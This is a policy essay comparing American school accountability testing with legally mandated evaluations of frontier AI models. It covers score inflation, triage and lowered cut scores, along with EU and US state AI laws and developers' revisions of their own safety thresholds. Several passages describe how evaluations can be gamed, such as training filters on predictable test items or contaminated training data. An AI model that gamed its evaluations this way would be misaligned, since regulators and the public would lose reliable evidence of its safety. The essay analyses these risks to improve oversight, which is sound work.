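# Lessons from school accountability testing for legally required AI evaluations

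## How school accountability tests work and what AI evaluation laws require

School accountability testing means judging schools by their pupils' scores on standardised tests. American states began with graduation exams in the 1970s, and in 2001 Congress passed a law requiring every state to act against low-scoring schools. Researchers have since measured how teachers and officials respond. Some schools taught more, and some drilled pupils on likely questions, excluded weak pupils from the results or occasionally cheated. In many places, scores rose more than learning did.

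AI developers now face similar rules. European Union law requires companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to evaluate them for serious risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about disclosing such work, and the Massachusetts Senate has voted to make developers hire outside evaluators. Anyone drafting such a rule has to decide what consequences a result should have, which models to test, what the test should include, who runs it, and how to tell if the results have stopped being informative. Education officials have already had to make each of these decisions for schools, usually more than once. But AI models and their developers differ from pupils and schools, so each lesson needs checking before anyone applies it to AI.

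An *accountability test* is a test whose results people use to judge the institution responsible for the test-takers. Its *stakes* are what that institution gains or loses from the result, including reputation. A *mandated AI evaluation* is a model test that a law requires the developer to run, commission or disclose. It may be a *capability evaluation*, which measures what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems, or a *safety evaluation*, which measures what the model tends to do or how well its safeguards work.

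### From a sample to a conclusion

A mathematics exam of fifty questions tests a small sample of what was taught over a year or more. People who read the score want to know how well the student learned all of that material, and hardly care about the fifty questions themselves. Specialists call the whole body of knowledge, skill or behaviour that a test is meant to measure the *domain*. We can infer from a score of 60% that a student has mastered about 60% of the domain only while the sampled part still represents the rest.

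Suppose, for example, that there are 20,000 words worth knowing and a pupil knows 12,000 of them, or 60%. If a teacher tests the pupil on 40 of the words, picked at random, the pupil will get 24 right on average. Luck typically shifts the score by about three words (the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or 7.7 percentage points), but it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. For such a short test, the score is a decent estimate of the share of all 20,000 words the pupil knows.

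Now suppose the teacher sees the list a week early and teaches all 40 words. The pupil already knew 24 of them, learns the other 16, and scores 40 out of 40. The pupil now knows 12,016 words, but anyone who reads the score in the usual way will conclude that the pupil knows all 20,000. The score has risen by 40 percentage points, while the share of the 20,000 words that the pupil knows has risen by less than a tenth of a point. To earn the same score without being taught the list, the pupil would have had to learn 8,000 more words.

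The pupil answers honestly and will still know those 40 words next week, but the answers can no longer be used to estimate how many of the other 19,960 words the pupil knows. Researchers call this *score inflation*, a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in what people wanted to measure. They have found a good deal of it on state tests by comparing the results with those of a second test.

Few teachers see the list in advance, but many notice patterns in the words tested, and that case is harder to judge. Suppose the examiners always take their words from the same 2,000, which appear in a popular set of textbooks. The pupil knows 1,200 of these, and the teacher drills the other 800. The score again rises to 100%, and this time the pupil's vocabulary grows to 12,800 words, or 64%. The pupil has learned something worthwhile, but the score still overstates their vocabulary by 36 points. Most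 arguments about *teaching to the test*, meaning preparation aimed at the particular test, are about cases like this.

The same reasoning applies to AI. An evaluator who gives a model 40 hacking tasks wants to know how well it hacks in general, and nearly all hacking lies outside those tasks. If the model's training data included the 40 tasks or close copies, which AI researchers call *contamination*, a high score is poor evidence of general hacking ability, just like the perfect vocabulary score.

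### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In a 1976 paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressures corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process they wanted to monitor. Schools were one of his examples. He wrote that achievement tests could be useful indicators where teachers taught for general competence, but that once scores became the goal of teaching, the tests would lose that value and harm the teaching.

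People often confuse this with Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. British officials had noticed a stable relation between the money supply and other economic quantities, but it broke down when they tried to use it to guide policy. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

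Goodhart's law covers damage to the measure, and Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity being measured. In the vocabulary example, both laws cover the fact that knowing the 40 tested words no longer predicts knowing the 20,000, but only Campbell's covers the loss of a week of lessons that the teacher would otherwise have spent on something else. For AI, the damage to the activity would include safety staff spending time preparing for the required test when they could be looking for problems outside it.

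Both laws predict the direction of the problem but not its size, which presumably depends on how much people stand to gain and how predictable the test is. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a survey of American testing from kindergarten through secondary school, draw on earlier work by Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton. They conclude that evidence that a test works, gathered when little depended on the scores, is inadequate once a government uses the test to judge schools. They complain that test developers have tended to validate a score first and leave concerns about its official use to others. The evidence for an AI benchmark would have the same gap if researchers built the benchmark out of curiosity and a regulator later adopted it.

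### Fifty years of American school testing

The consequences of American school tests have changed several times, and who faces them has changed too. In the 1970s, pupils faced them. By the end of the decade, at least 29 states had introduced *minimum competency tests* because they were worried about youth unemployment and weak diplomas. To graduate, a pupil typically had to reach a *cut score*, the score that separates one official category from the next. States set the cut score low and allowed many retakes. Ho and Polikoff quote one scholar who described the typical test as "legislated as a lion but implemented as a lamb". They see the same pattern in later decades, when politicians announced unrealistic goals and flexibility followed.

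In 1983 a federal commission complained in *A Nation at Risk* that minimum requirements tended to become the maximum, and it called for higher standards. A year later the education secretary, Terrel Bell, released a one-page chart comparing the states on graduation rates and college-entrance scores. His department had planned a small press conference in his office, but it became the largest in the department's history. The states' chief education officers conceded in a report that such comparisons had technical problems and that more of them were now politically inevitable.

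During the 1990s, states shifted the consequences of test results from pupils to schools. By 1999, according to Ho and Polikoff, 36 states had committed to publishing school report cards, and 19 gave each school an overall rating. Sixteen had the legal power to reconstitute failing schools, and 13 paid rewards to successful ones.

The No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, extended this approach to the whole country. Each state wrote its own standards, tested pupils in reading and mathematics, and chose the cut score for "proficient". The share of proficient pupils had to rise on a schedule to 100% by 2014, in the school as a whole and in each sizeable group of pupils by race, income, disability and command of English. A school failed if any group missed a single target. Repeated failure brought a public label, then a right for pupils to transfer, then extra tutoring, and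 eventually possible closure or state takeover. Schools also had to test 95% of each group, so that they could not leave out the weakest pupils.

This was very strict on paper, but states had room to soften it. In an example from Ho and Polikoff, a school has 100 pupils, 50 of them proficient, in a year when the target is 75%. A provision called Safe Harbor gave credit to any school that cut its number of non-proficient pupils by a tenth, so this school needs only five more proficient pupils. California then subtracted an allowance for statistical noise, which reduced the five to two. A school at 52% could therefore meet a target of 75%. Kentucky's technical choices alone reduced the number of failing schools by 75% compared with stricter choices.

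By 2011 the 100% deadline was close, and almost nobody thought it reasonable. The Department of Education began to waive parts of the law for states that agreed to measure pupils' growth as well as their level, and to concentrate on the weakest 15% or so of schools. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 made much of this permanent. States must now identify the lowest 5% of schools that receive federal money for poor pupils, high schools that graduate fewer than 67% of their pupils, and schools where particular groups do badly. States have a good deal of freedom in deciding how to respond. They must also judge schools on something besides test scores and graduation rates, and most chose chronic absence. Because the law targets the lowest 5%, some schools will always be identified, however well they are doing.

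The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that began in 1969, stayed mostly outside the accountability system. State tests cover nearly every pupil in the tested grades and produce a score for each pupil and school. NAEP tests only samples of pupils, and each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the full set can cover far more of a subject than one child could complete. Officials report results for the nation, the states and some large urban districts (27 in 2019). State-level testing began as a voluntary trial in 1990, and No Child Left Behind later required states to take part in reading and mathematics every two years as a condition of federal funding.

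Schools face no consequences for their NAEP results, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for the test. Ho and Polikoff still call it low-stakes rather than no-stakes, since state comparisons attract attention. Because the test is the same in every state, federal statisticians can place each state's "proficient" cutoff on the NAEP scale. Under No Child Left Behind, they found that these cutoffs varied widely between states. Researchers also usually use NAEP as the *audit test* for state results. An audit test is a second, low-stakes test of the same domain, used to check whether gains on the first test are real.

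### What AI law required in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2025, *Article 55* of its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Systemic risk means risk on the scale of the whole EU market. As the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains, the law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Lawmakers and companies disagree about which models such thresholds should cover.

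The Act contains no list of tests. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 supplies much of the detail. Developers who sign it commit to writing a safety framework, evaluating their models against it, and in most cases bringing in independent evaluators. They also commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty took effect. Since then, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a sequence that starts with paperwork and escalates. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, its AI Office may evaluate a model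 itself if the paperwork does not settle whether a developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the practical terms of evaluators' access. They can be given access to a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the logs and know the questions next time, which is the problem the vocabulary test showed.

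Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 101* gives four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's provisions, withholding information or supplying false information, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access for an evaluation. A bad test result is not a ground for a fine. The closest equivalent to a failing grade is the Commission's power, under the implementing regulation, to keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure. To use it, the Commission needs both a risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer has infringed the Act.

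American law is lighter. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Violations, including failure to follow their own framework, can cost them up to $1 million each. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. An earlier draft included a stronger check, independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped it to meet opponents' objections (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

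New York and Illinois have followed California's model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, finds that all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Massachusetts may go further. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the text of an amendment Senator Rush offered on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every 180 days and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow their published rules. They would also have to hire an outside evaluator at least every 120 days to assess each kind of catastrophic risk. An earlier Massachusetts bill defined catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury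 of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents, would have to consider whether the models could automate AI research, and would publish any disagreement with the company's risk report.

None of this is law yet. The Senate passed its version on 24 July as part of an economic development bill. The House had passed its own version, without these provisions, by 148 votes to 2, and negotiators have had both texts since 30 July, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Anthropic has split from Google and OpenAI over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Any bill that does not reach the governor by 5 January 2027 expires. In November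 the House majority leader told Lisinski (2026), in *Lower your expectations*, that legislators would probably not finish all 13 bills then in negotiation, and in early December they still could not tell Lisinski whether all of them would get through.

At the federal level, AI companies have made voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, told the White House they would test the security of their AI systems before release, with independent experts doing part of the testing.

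So a model can do badly in its evaluation without its developer breaking any of these laws. The table compares the consequences of a bad result under these laws with those under the old school law.

| Rule | Who tests | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|
| No Child Left Behind (schools) | The state | Label, transfers, tutoring, possible closure, in a fixed order |
| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission if it chooses | Nothing automatic; the Commission may investigate and order changes |
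| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer holds the model back if it fails the developer's own criteria |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer | No official pass mark; in California, a penalty if the developer ignores its own framework |
| Massachusetts Senate provision (pending) | An outside evaluator | Publication of the findings |

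China is the exception among major jurisdictions, with a standard for public chatbots that sets a minimum share of acceptable answers.

### The two systems side by side

Ho and Polikoff sort accountability systems by five questions: who holds whom accountable, by what mechanism, using which scores, for what purpose, and with what unintended harm.

School accountability runs through a long chain. Federal officials judge states, states judge districts and schools, and schools judge teachers and pupils. People lower down can use the same scores to demand help from those above, because a low score may reflect poor effort or poor support, and the test alone cannot show which. The AI chain is shorter, with a government directly overseeing a handful of very rich companies. Lack of resources is a much weaker excuse for these companies, but they also choose the test, which no school did under No Child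 Left Behind.

School accountability and the AI laws differ most in their mechanism. No Child Left Behind tied penalties to scores by formula, while the AI laws rely mainly on what Ho and Polikoff call *public accountability*, which means publishing results with no consequence fixed in advance, in the hope that publicity will bring improvement. The evidence from schools is discouraging. Early research by Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond found that states that only published report cards did not get the gains that states with consequences did, and few people seem to look at California's public dashboard of school results. Publicity could work better for AI because the readers of AI disclosures include regulators, investors and rival laboratories with the skill to find flaws in a report, but nobody has measured this yet.

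A school's result was a single figure, the percentage of pupils who scored as proficient on a test given in every school in the state. AI developers run many evaluations of their own choosing and finish with a written judgement about the risk that remains. The lack of a single score should reduce the incentive to focus on raising it. But it also leaves outsiders with no figure to compare across companies or years, and comparisons of that kind revealed score inflation in schools.

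School accountability tests and AI evaluation laws serve somewhat different purposes. School testing was meant to raise achievement and signal what was worth teaching, and a higher score was always better. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's law chiefly as a way to produce evidence about risks to inform later policy. When an AI evaluation measures a dangerous ability, the developer may prefer a low score.

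The unintended harms that Ho and Polikoff list in schools include inflated scores, a narrowed curriculum, cheating, and triage, in which teachers concentrate on the pupils nearest the cut score. The AI laws are too new to have a similar record, but some of their drafters clearly expected problems. The European Commission considers whether an expert has had contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. The Massachusetts amendment would let a developer pay its evaluator but forbid making the fee depend on the findings. It would also allow the attorney general to publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on how often they had found real problems.

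## Setting the consequences and the passing line

Supporters of school accountability argued that American schools lacked focus because nobody in them had much to gain or lose from how much pupils learned. They expected principals and teachers to concentrate on teaching if states published results and penalised bad ones. Critics expected schools to find easier ways to raise their scores. Each side was right about some schools, and researchers have partly explained why schools responded differently.

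### Whether pressure on schools raised learning

No Child Left Behind took effect in every state in the same school year, so researchers could not compare states with the law to states without it. National trends were little help, because a recession and new standards for mathematics teaching arrived at about the same time. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2010) instead compared two groups of states. About half the states already rated their schools and threatened the worst ones with penalties, so the federal law changed little for them. For the rest, the threat was new. If penalties raise learning, scores in the second group should have risen further above their earlier trend than scores in the first group.

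The researchers measured learning with NAEP, a test schools had little reason to prepare for. By 2007, fourth-graders in a state new to accountability scored 7.2 points higher in mathematics on NAEP's 500-point scale than they would have if the state had adopted accountability in 1997. That is 0.23 of a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread, and would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The eighth-grade gain was 0.10 SD, which could be due to chance.

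Dee and Jacob found no clear gain in reading. They call the effect uncertain, because reading scores had moved erratically before the law, which makes this method unreliable. They also checked science, since schools might have neglected it to make time for the subjects that counted. Science scores did not measurably change, and the data were precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.1 SD. Overall, this is decent evidence that young children learned more mathematics because of the law. The true effect may be larger, because the law probably put some extra pressure on the comparison states too.

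NAEP gains are only gains in test scores, but *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) looked at what happened to pupils years later. It used records of 887,713 people who entered Texas high schools in the second half of the 1990s. Texas rated each high school mainly by the share of tenth-graders who passed exams in reading, writing and mathematics. The rating depended on the school's lowest pass rate in any subject for any sizeable group of pupils. To avoid the bottom rating, Low-Performing, a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995, rising by five points a year to 50% in 2000. The second-best rating, Recognized, required 70% at first and 80% from 1998.

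Because these lines moved, a school could be safe one year and in danger the next with much the same pupils. The researchers estimated each school's chance of getting each rating, then compared year groups in the same school that had faced different degrees of pressure. Almost all the long-run effects fell on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam before entering high school. About 10% of these pupils attended a four-year college and 5% earned a bachelor's degree, and their average earnings at 25 were about $14,000. The table shows how pressure changed those figures.

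| Later outcome for pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of Low-Performing | School with a chance of Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 percentage points | −1.8 percentage points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 percentage points | −0.7 percentage points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

So the same state's tests helped weak pupils in one kind of school and harmed them in another. Deming and colleagues think schools chose the easiest way to get a better rating. Schools near the lowest line had about 212 pupils in a year group, many of whom were failing, so they could avoid the lowest rating only by teaching a lot of them better. Their weak pupils took more mathematics courses, which seems to explain most of those pupils' later gains in degrees and earnings. Schools close to the Recognized line were smaller, and most of their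 pupils already passed, so a few pupils could decide the rating. Many of these schools moved weak pupils into special education, where their scores did not count.

The study compares schools under more and less pressure within one system, so it cannot show whether Texans would have been better off without the system. But it does suggest asking, for any proposed passing line, what the easiest way to reach it would be.

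From 1992 the government published exam results for every secondary school in England and Wales, and newspapers ranked the schools in league tables. In July 2001 the new Welsh government stopped publishing the results because it saw the tables as part of a consumerist approach to public services that it wanted to avoid. The exams, the curriculum and school inspections stayed much the same in both countries. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, could therefore test the effect of publication by using England to estimate how Welsh pupils would have done if the tables had continued.

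Welsh pupils lost 1.92 grades each at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, or roughly one grade in each of two subjects. This is 0.086 SD, a little over a third of the American gain in fourth-grade mathematics. The headline figure newspapers used to rank schools, the share of pupils with five good passes, fell by 3.4 percentage points. Schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect. Relative to the usual differences between schools, pupils' total grades fell about as much as the headline figure, so Welsh schools had not merely stopped gaming that figure. However, GCSEs matter a great deal to pupils, and teachers prepare them for these exams, so some of the fall may have come from less coaching. The study has no equivalent of NAEP to check this.

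The Welsh result seems to conflict with the American finding that published report cards achieved little without penalties. The most likely explanation is that funding followed pupils in the system England and Wales had shared, so parents could act on published results by avoiding a school, which then lost income.

Daniel Koretz judges school accountability testing a failure. In *The Testing Charade* (2017), he accepts that mathematics improved in elementary schools, but sees no appreciable gain in reading or in high school mathematics after decades of concentrating on those two subjects. He weighs the elementary gains against inflated scores, cheating, and lessons that teachers gave up to test preparation. His reading of the gains is close to Dee and Jacob's. He differs from the policy's defenders mainly in giving more weight to the harms, many of which never appear in an estimate of average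 scores. The Texas results partly support him, since the pupils who lost out were in schools trying to win a better rating.

### Disclosure duties and release gates for AI

An AI law can impose either a *disclosure duty*, which requires a developer to publish its evaluation results but lets it release the model regardless of them, or a *release gate*, which keeps a model off the market until it passes. American state legislatures have mostly chosen disclosure. The Welsh study is the best evidence from schools for that choice. It suggests that disclosure can work when the people who read the results can withhold something from the organisation being evaluated.

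Some readers can use AI disclosures to protect their own interests, as a parent protects their child by avoiding a bad school. A bank that learns that a model leaks customer data can buy a different one. But if the bank avoids a model with weak safeguards against bioweapons, it protects hardly anyone, because another customer could still use the model to attack strangers. Market pressure should therefore be weaker for catastrophic risks than it was for schools, and disclosure would have to work mainly through regulators, courts, insurers and the AI company's reputation.

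Burgess and colleagues also found evidence that schools disclose selectively when publication is voluntary. After the official tables ended, Welsh schools could still publish their own results. Of the 17 secondary schools the researchers checked in Cardiff, 12 did so. The other five had significantly lower results than the local average. In Plymouth, England, only six of 16 schools posted their own results online, and all six were above average. Lawmakers who let AI developers choose which evaluations to report should expect the same pattern. The remedy is to specify in advance which results every developer must publish, and in what form, so that any omission is obvious.

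A release gate puts far more pressure on AI developers than Texas put on its schools. Texas paid successful schools bonuses of up to $5,000, while a month's delay could cost a leading AI company a large amount of revenue. So it matters even more what the easiest way to pass is. Suppose a model must block 95% of the harmful requests in a test. If the developer can guess the requests, it can train a filter on close copies of them and pass within days, without making the model much safer. If it cannot guess them, it has to improve its safeguards against harmful requests in general, as the Texas schools near the bottom line had to improve their teaching. A gate built on a predictable test could well be worse than a disclosure duty, because a pass would reassure people without showing much about the model's safety.

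### Attention to pupils just below the line

No Child Left Behind measured schools by their pass rates, which count a pupil who misses the cut score by one point the same as one who misses by forty. A school's pass rate doesn't rise when a pupil improves but stays below the cut score, or when a pupil already above it improves further.

Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the ten pupils in a class score 20, 31, 42, 50, 55, 57, 58, 66, 74 and 87. Three pupils pass, and the average is 54. The teacher has 20 extra hours to give, and each hour raises one pupil's score by one point.

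If the teacher gives every pupil two hours, each score rises by two points. The pupil on 58 reaches 60, so four pupils pass. The teacher could instead give ten hours to the pupil on 50, five to the pupil on 55, three to the pupil on 57 and two to the pupil on 58. All four would reach 60, so seven pupils would pass.

| Use of the 20 hours | Average score | Pupils who pass |
|---|---|---|
| No extra teaching | 54 | 3 |
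| Two hours for each pupil | 56 | 4 |
| All hours for the four pupils just below the line | 56 | 7 |

The class learns the same amount either way, but the pass rate is 40% in one case and 70% in the other. A teacher trying to raise the pass rate has the least reason to help the pupil on 20, because spending all 20 hours on that pupil would double the score to 40 without changing the pass rate.

Some schools followed this logic openly. In *Below the bubble*, Booher-Jennings (2005) studied an urban elementary school in Texas where teachers shifted resources to "bubble kids", pupils they thought were close to passing. Teachers also favoured pupils whose scores would count towards the school's rating. Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* reprints a passage from Booher-Jennings in which a consultant has teachers colour the safe pupils green, the hopeless ones red and the bubble pupils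 yellow. The consultant tells them to concentrate on the yellow group: "They'll give you the biggest return on your investment."

In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) looked for the same behaviour in test scores across Chicago, a district of 421,000 pupils. They compared pupils' scores with those of earlier pupils on two occasions when the stakes rose, a local reform in 1996 and the arrival of No Child Left Behind. Both times, pupils in the middle gained most. The weakest pupils did not gain in reading or mathematics, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. They conclude that the choice of proficiency standard determines how teachers divide their time between pupils of different ability.

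Other researchers did not find this everywhere. Education Week (2007) contrasted the Chicago results with a study in which schools had helped pupils at risk of failing without holding back the most gifted. In Dee and Jacob's national data, the mathematics gains were especially large around the 10th percentile, well below nearly every state's cut score, and gains at the 90th percentile were only four points smaller. Dee and Jacob also cite Dale Ballou and Matthew Springer, who found in seven states that the law particularly helped weaker pupils, and John Krieg, who found in Washington state that pupils at both extremes did worse in schools facing sanctions. Schools seem to have been tempted by triage, but many resisted it. One plausible reason is that the law's targets were due to reach 100%, so a school that ignored its weakest young pupils would struggle to meet them later.

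The same temptation would arise in AI wherever a rule counts passes. Suppose a developer must block 95% of attacks in each of several areas, and regulators and journalists compare companies by the number of areas passed. Its model blocks 93% of attempts to get help with hacking and 60% of attempts to get help with biological weapons. Engineers can gain a pass by raising the hacking figure two points. Cutting the failures on biological weapons from 40% to 20% would probably protect far more people, but the model would still fail in that area.

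Texas avoided this problem by rating a school on its worst result, which made the weakest area the one worth fixing. A regulator could do the same. It could also require percentages along with the verdicts. In the classroom example, anyone who saw the average score would know that the two uses of the 20 hours had produced equal learning.

Single cutoffs cause another difficulty when the test measures a dangerous ability. A model just below the threshold is nearly as dangerous as one just above it, and test error may be larger than the gap between their scores. Anthropic dealt with this in May 2025 by applying stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, because it could no longer rule out that it had. A law could likewise require precautions at a lower score than the one that defines the danger, so that a developer gains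 less by scoring just below the danger threshold.

### Easier cut scores

Teachers can raise a pass rate by helping more pupils reach the pass mark, but state officials can raise it by lowering the mark. If the school in the example lowers its pass mark from 60 to 50, seven pupils pass without any extra teaching, as many as the teacher helped to pass with 20 hours of it.

No Child Left Behind gave states a motive to lower their cut scores, because a high cut score exposed more of their schools to federal penalties. Dee and Jacob estimate that states new to accountability lowered their fourth-grade mathematics standards by the equivalent of 8 to 10 NAEP points between 2003 and 2007, while states with older systems did not. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change, partly because only some states had the data.

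To make such estimates, statisticians have to place each state's cut score on the NAEP scale. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) gives an example in which 70% of a state's pupils pass the state test. The statisticians then find the NAEP score that 70% of the state's pupils reached or exceeded, which is 241 in the example, and treat it as the equivalent of the state's cut score.

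Suppose the state lowers its cut score and 80% pass, while pupils do no better on NAEP. The NAEP equivalent drops to the score that 80% of them reached, which must be 241 or less. Anyone comparing the two years can see that the passing line has probably moved. But coaching for the state test could also raise the pass rate without raising NAEP scores, and the equivalent would then fall even if officials had left the cut score alone. A falling equivalent is therefore a reason to check the state's records, which usually show whether the cut score changed.

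Most states' definitions of "proficient" are much easier to meet than NAEP's. The National Center for Education Statistics' *2024 preliminary findings* cover fourth-grade reading in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. In 46 of these 51 places, the line for "proficient" fell within the range that NAEP labels Basic. Only Massachusetts and Rhode Island reached NAEP's Proficient level, while Iowa, Maine and Virginia were below Basic. The lower lines don't prove that officials were cheating, because NAEP's Proficient level means a solid command of challenging material, which is more than doing grade-level work. Yee and Cramer warn against treating it as the right standard for every state. Changes in a state's line over time are more revealing, and several states have recently made large ones.

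Oklahoma set its cut scores in 2017 to match national standards. In 2024 it replaced them with easier ones, and according to News From The States, the state's documents show that nobody considered NAEP in setting them. A testing expert later said the commissioners who approved the change had not known how far it would separate Oklahoma's expectations from national ones. When officials announced better results, they did not mention the new standards. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* reports that under the old standards the 2024 results would have been level with 2023 or slightly lower, according to state records obtained by a local news organisation. In spring 2025 the commission restored the 2023 cut scores. Pass rates fell as a result, but the State of Oklahoma's *Understanding Oklahoma's 2025 Assessment Results* (2025) explained that the drop did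 not mean pupils had learned less.

Wisconsin was more open about its change. RealClearInvestigations' *Schoolhouse Limbo* (2024) reports that English proficiency there rose nine points to 48% in 2024 after the state changed its tests and standards. The state education department told people not to compare the new figure with earlier ones. Its superintendent argued that the old cut scores had followed NAEP's extremely high level and that the new ones better reflected what pupils could do. Route Fifty's *Responding to post-pandemic norms, more states are lowering test standards* (2024) lists Alaska among the states that made similar changes.

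New York lowered its cut scores in 2023, and officials said they were responding to the "new normal" after the pandemic. They too said the new rates were not comparable with the old ones. But Empire Center's *As Math and Reading Proficiency Went Up, Cut Scores Went Down* points out that they posted the two years' figures side by side. The following year, the state reported improvement across the board while its proficiency rates declined on half of the NAEP tests.

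Illinois followed in August 2025, lowering the scores pupils need to count as proficient. Its board of education said the previous levels had mislabelled many pupils as less successful and less prepared for college than they were (quoted in Nelson, 2025). The board expected the change to raise proficiency rates by 12 percentage points in reading and 10 in mathematics, according to the Illinois Policy Institute's *Virginia raises bar for students while Illinois hides struggles*. The institute, which campaigns against the change, also reports there that Virginia has raised its standards.

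The officials' reasons are plausible. A cut score is a judgement about how much is enough, and a state that fails two-thirds of its pupils may have set the score too high. But a state could give the same reasons to hide bad results, so the reasons alone do not show whether it is correcting a mistake. Oklahoma's critics made progress only when they saw the new results scored under the old rule.

### AI developers that revise their own thresholds

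AI developers have more freedom than states had under No Child Left Behind. A state could choose its cut score, but federal law set which subjects it had to test and what followed from failure. Under California's law, a developer decides which level of ability counts as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches that level. California can penalise a developer for breaking its published framework, which gives cautious company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. No Child Left Behind similarly discouraged high standards, because a state that set them was more exposed to the consequences of failure than one that set low standards.

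AI thresholds are also harder to pin down than a school's cut score, because they are usually descriptions rather than numbers. One example is a model that could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. A developer can become more lenient about the evidence without changing the wording. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Its automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied partly on a survey of its own staff. They may have answered honestly, but an outsider cannot check whether they would have applied the same standard a year earlier.

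Companies have also changed the wording, sometimes as their models approached the line. OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, and barred the release of any model still rated above medium after safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached medium in only one area, persuasion. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would reserve the framework for severe risks that met criteria such as being measurable and hard to reverse, and would handle persuasion through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour.

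The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. This resembles a state lowering its cut score because its neighbours have, although few states have written down such a provision in advance.

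In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, citing its own research on how AI systems manipulate people. It also extended its safety reviews to some models that only its own staff would use. The two companies had moved their lines in opposite directions on much the same risk, much like Illinois and Virginia.

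Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its third level of security to a model, it dropped that level's requirement to protect the model's weights from employees with access to the systems that handled them. Version 3.0, in February 2026, made a larger change. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a plan of safety goals and regular published risk reports, and kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

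Anthropic's reasons were that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to show clearly whether a model had crossed a line, that governments had acted slowly, and that a single company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In effect, Anthropic had replaced most of a release gate with a duty to disclose. The argument about competitors is serious, but it supports putting the gate in law, where it would bind every company at once, much more strongly than it supports letting each company move its own gate.

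Developers will sometimes need to revise a threshold, since they wrote the first ones before anyone knew what these models would be like. California requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That is better than what Oklahoma did in 2024, but the school record suggests that the justification is the least informative part. A stronger rule would make the developer report how its newest model does under both the old threshold and the new one. It could also delay the new threshold until the next model, so that no developer could change the threshold for a model already in testing.

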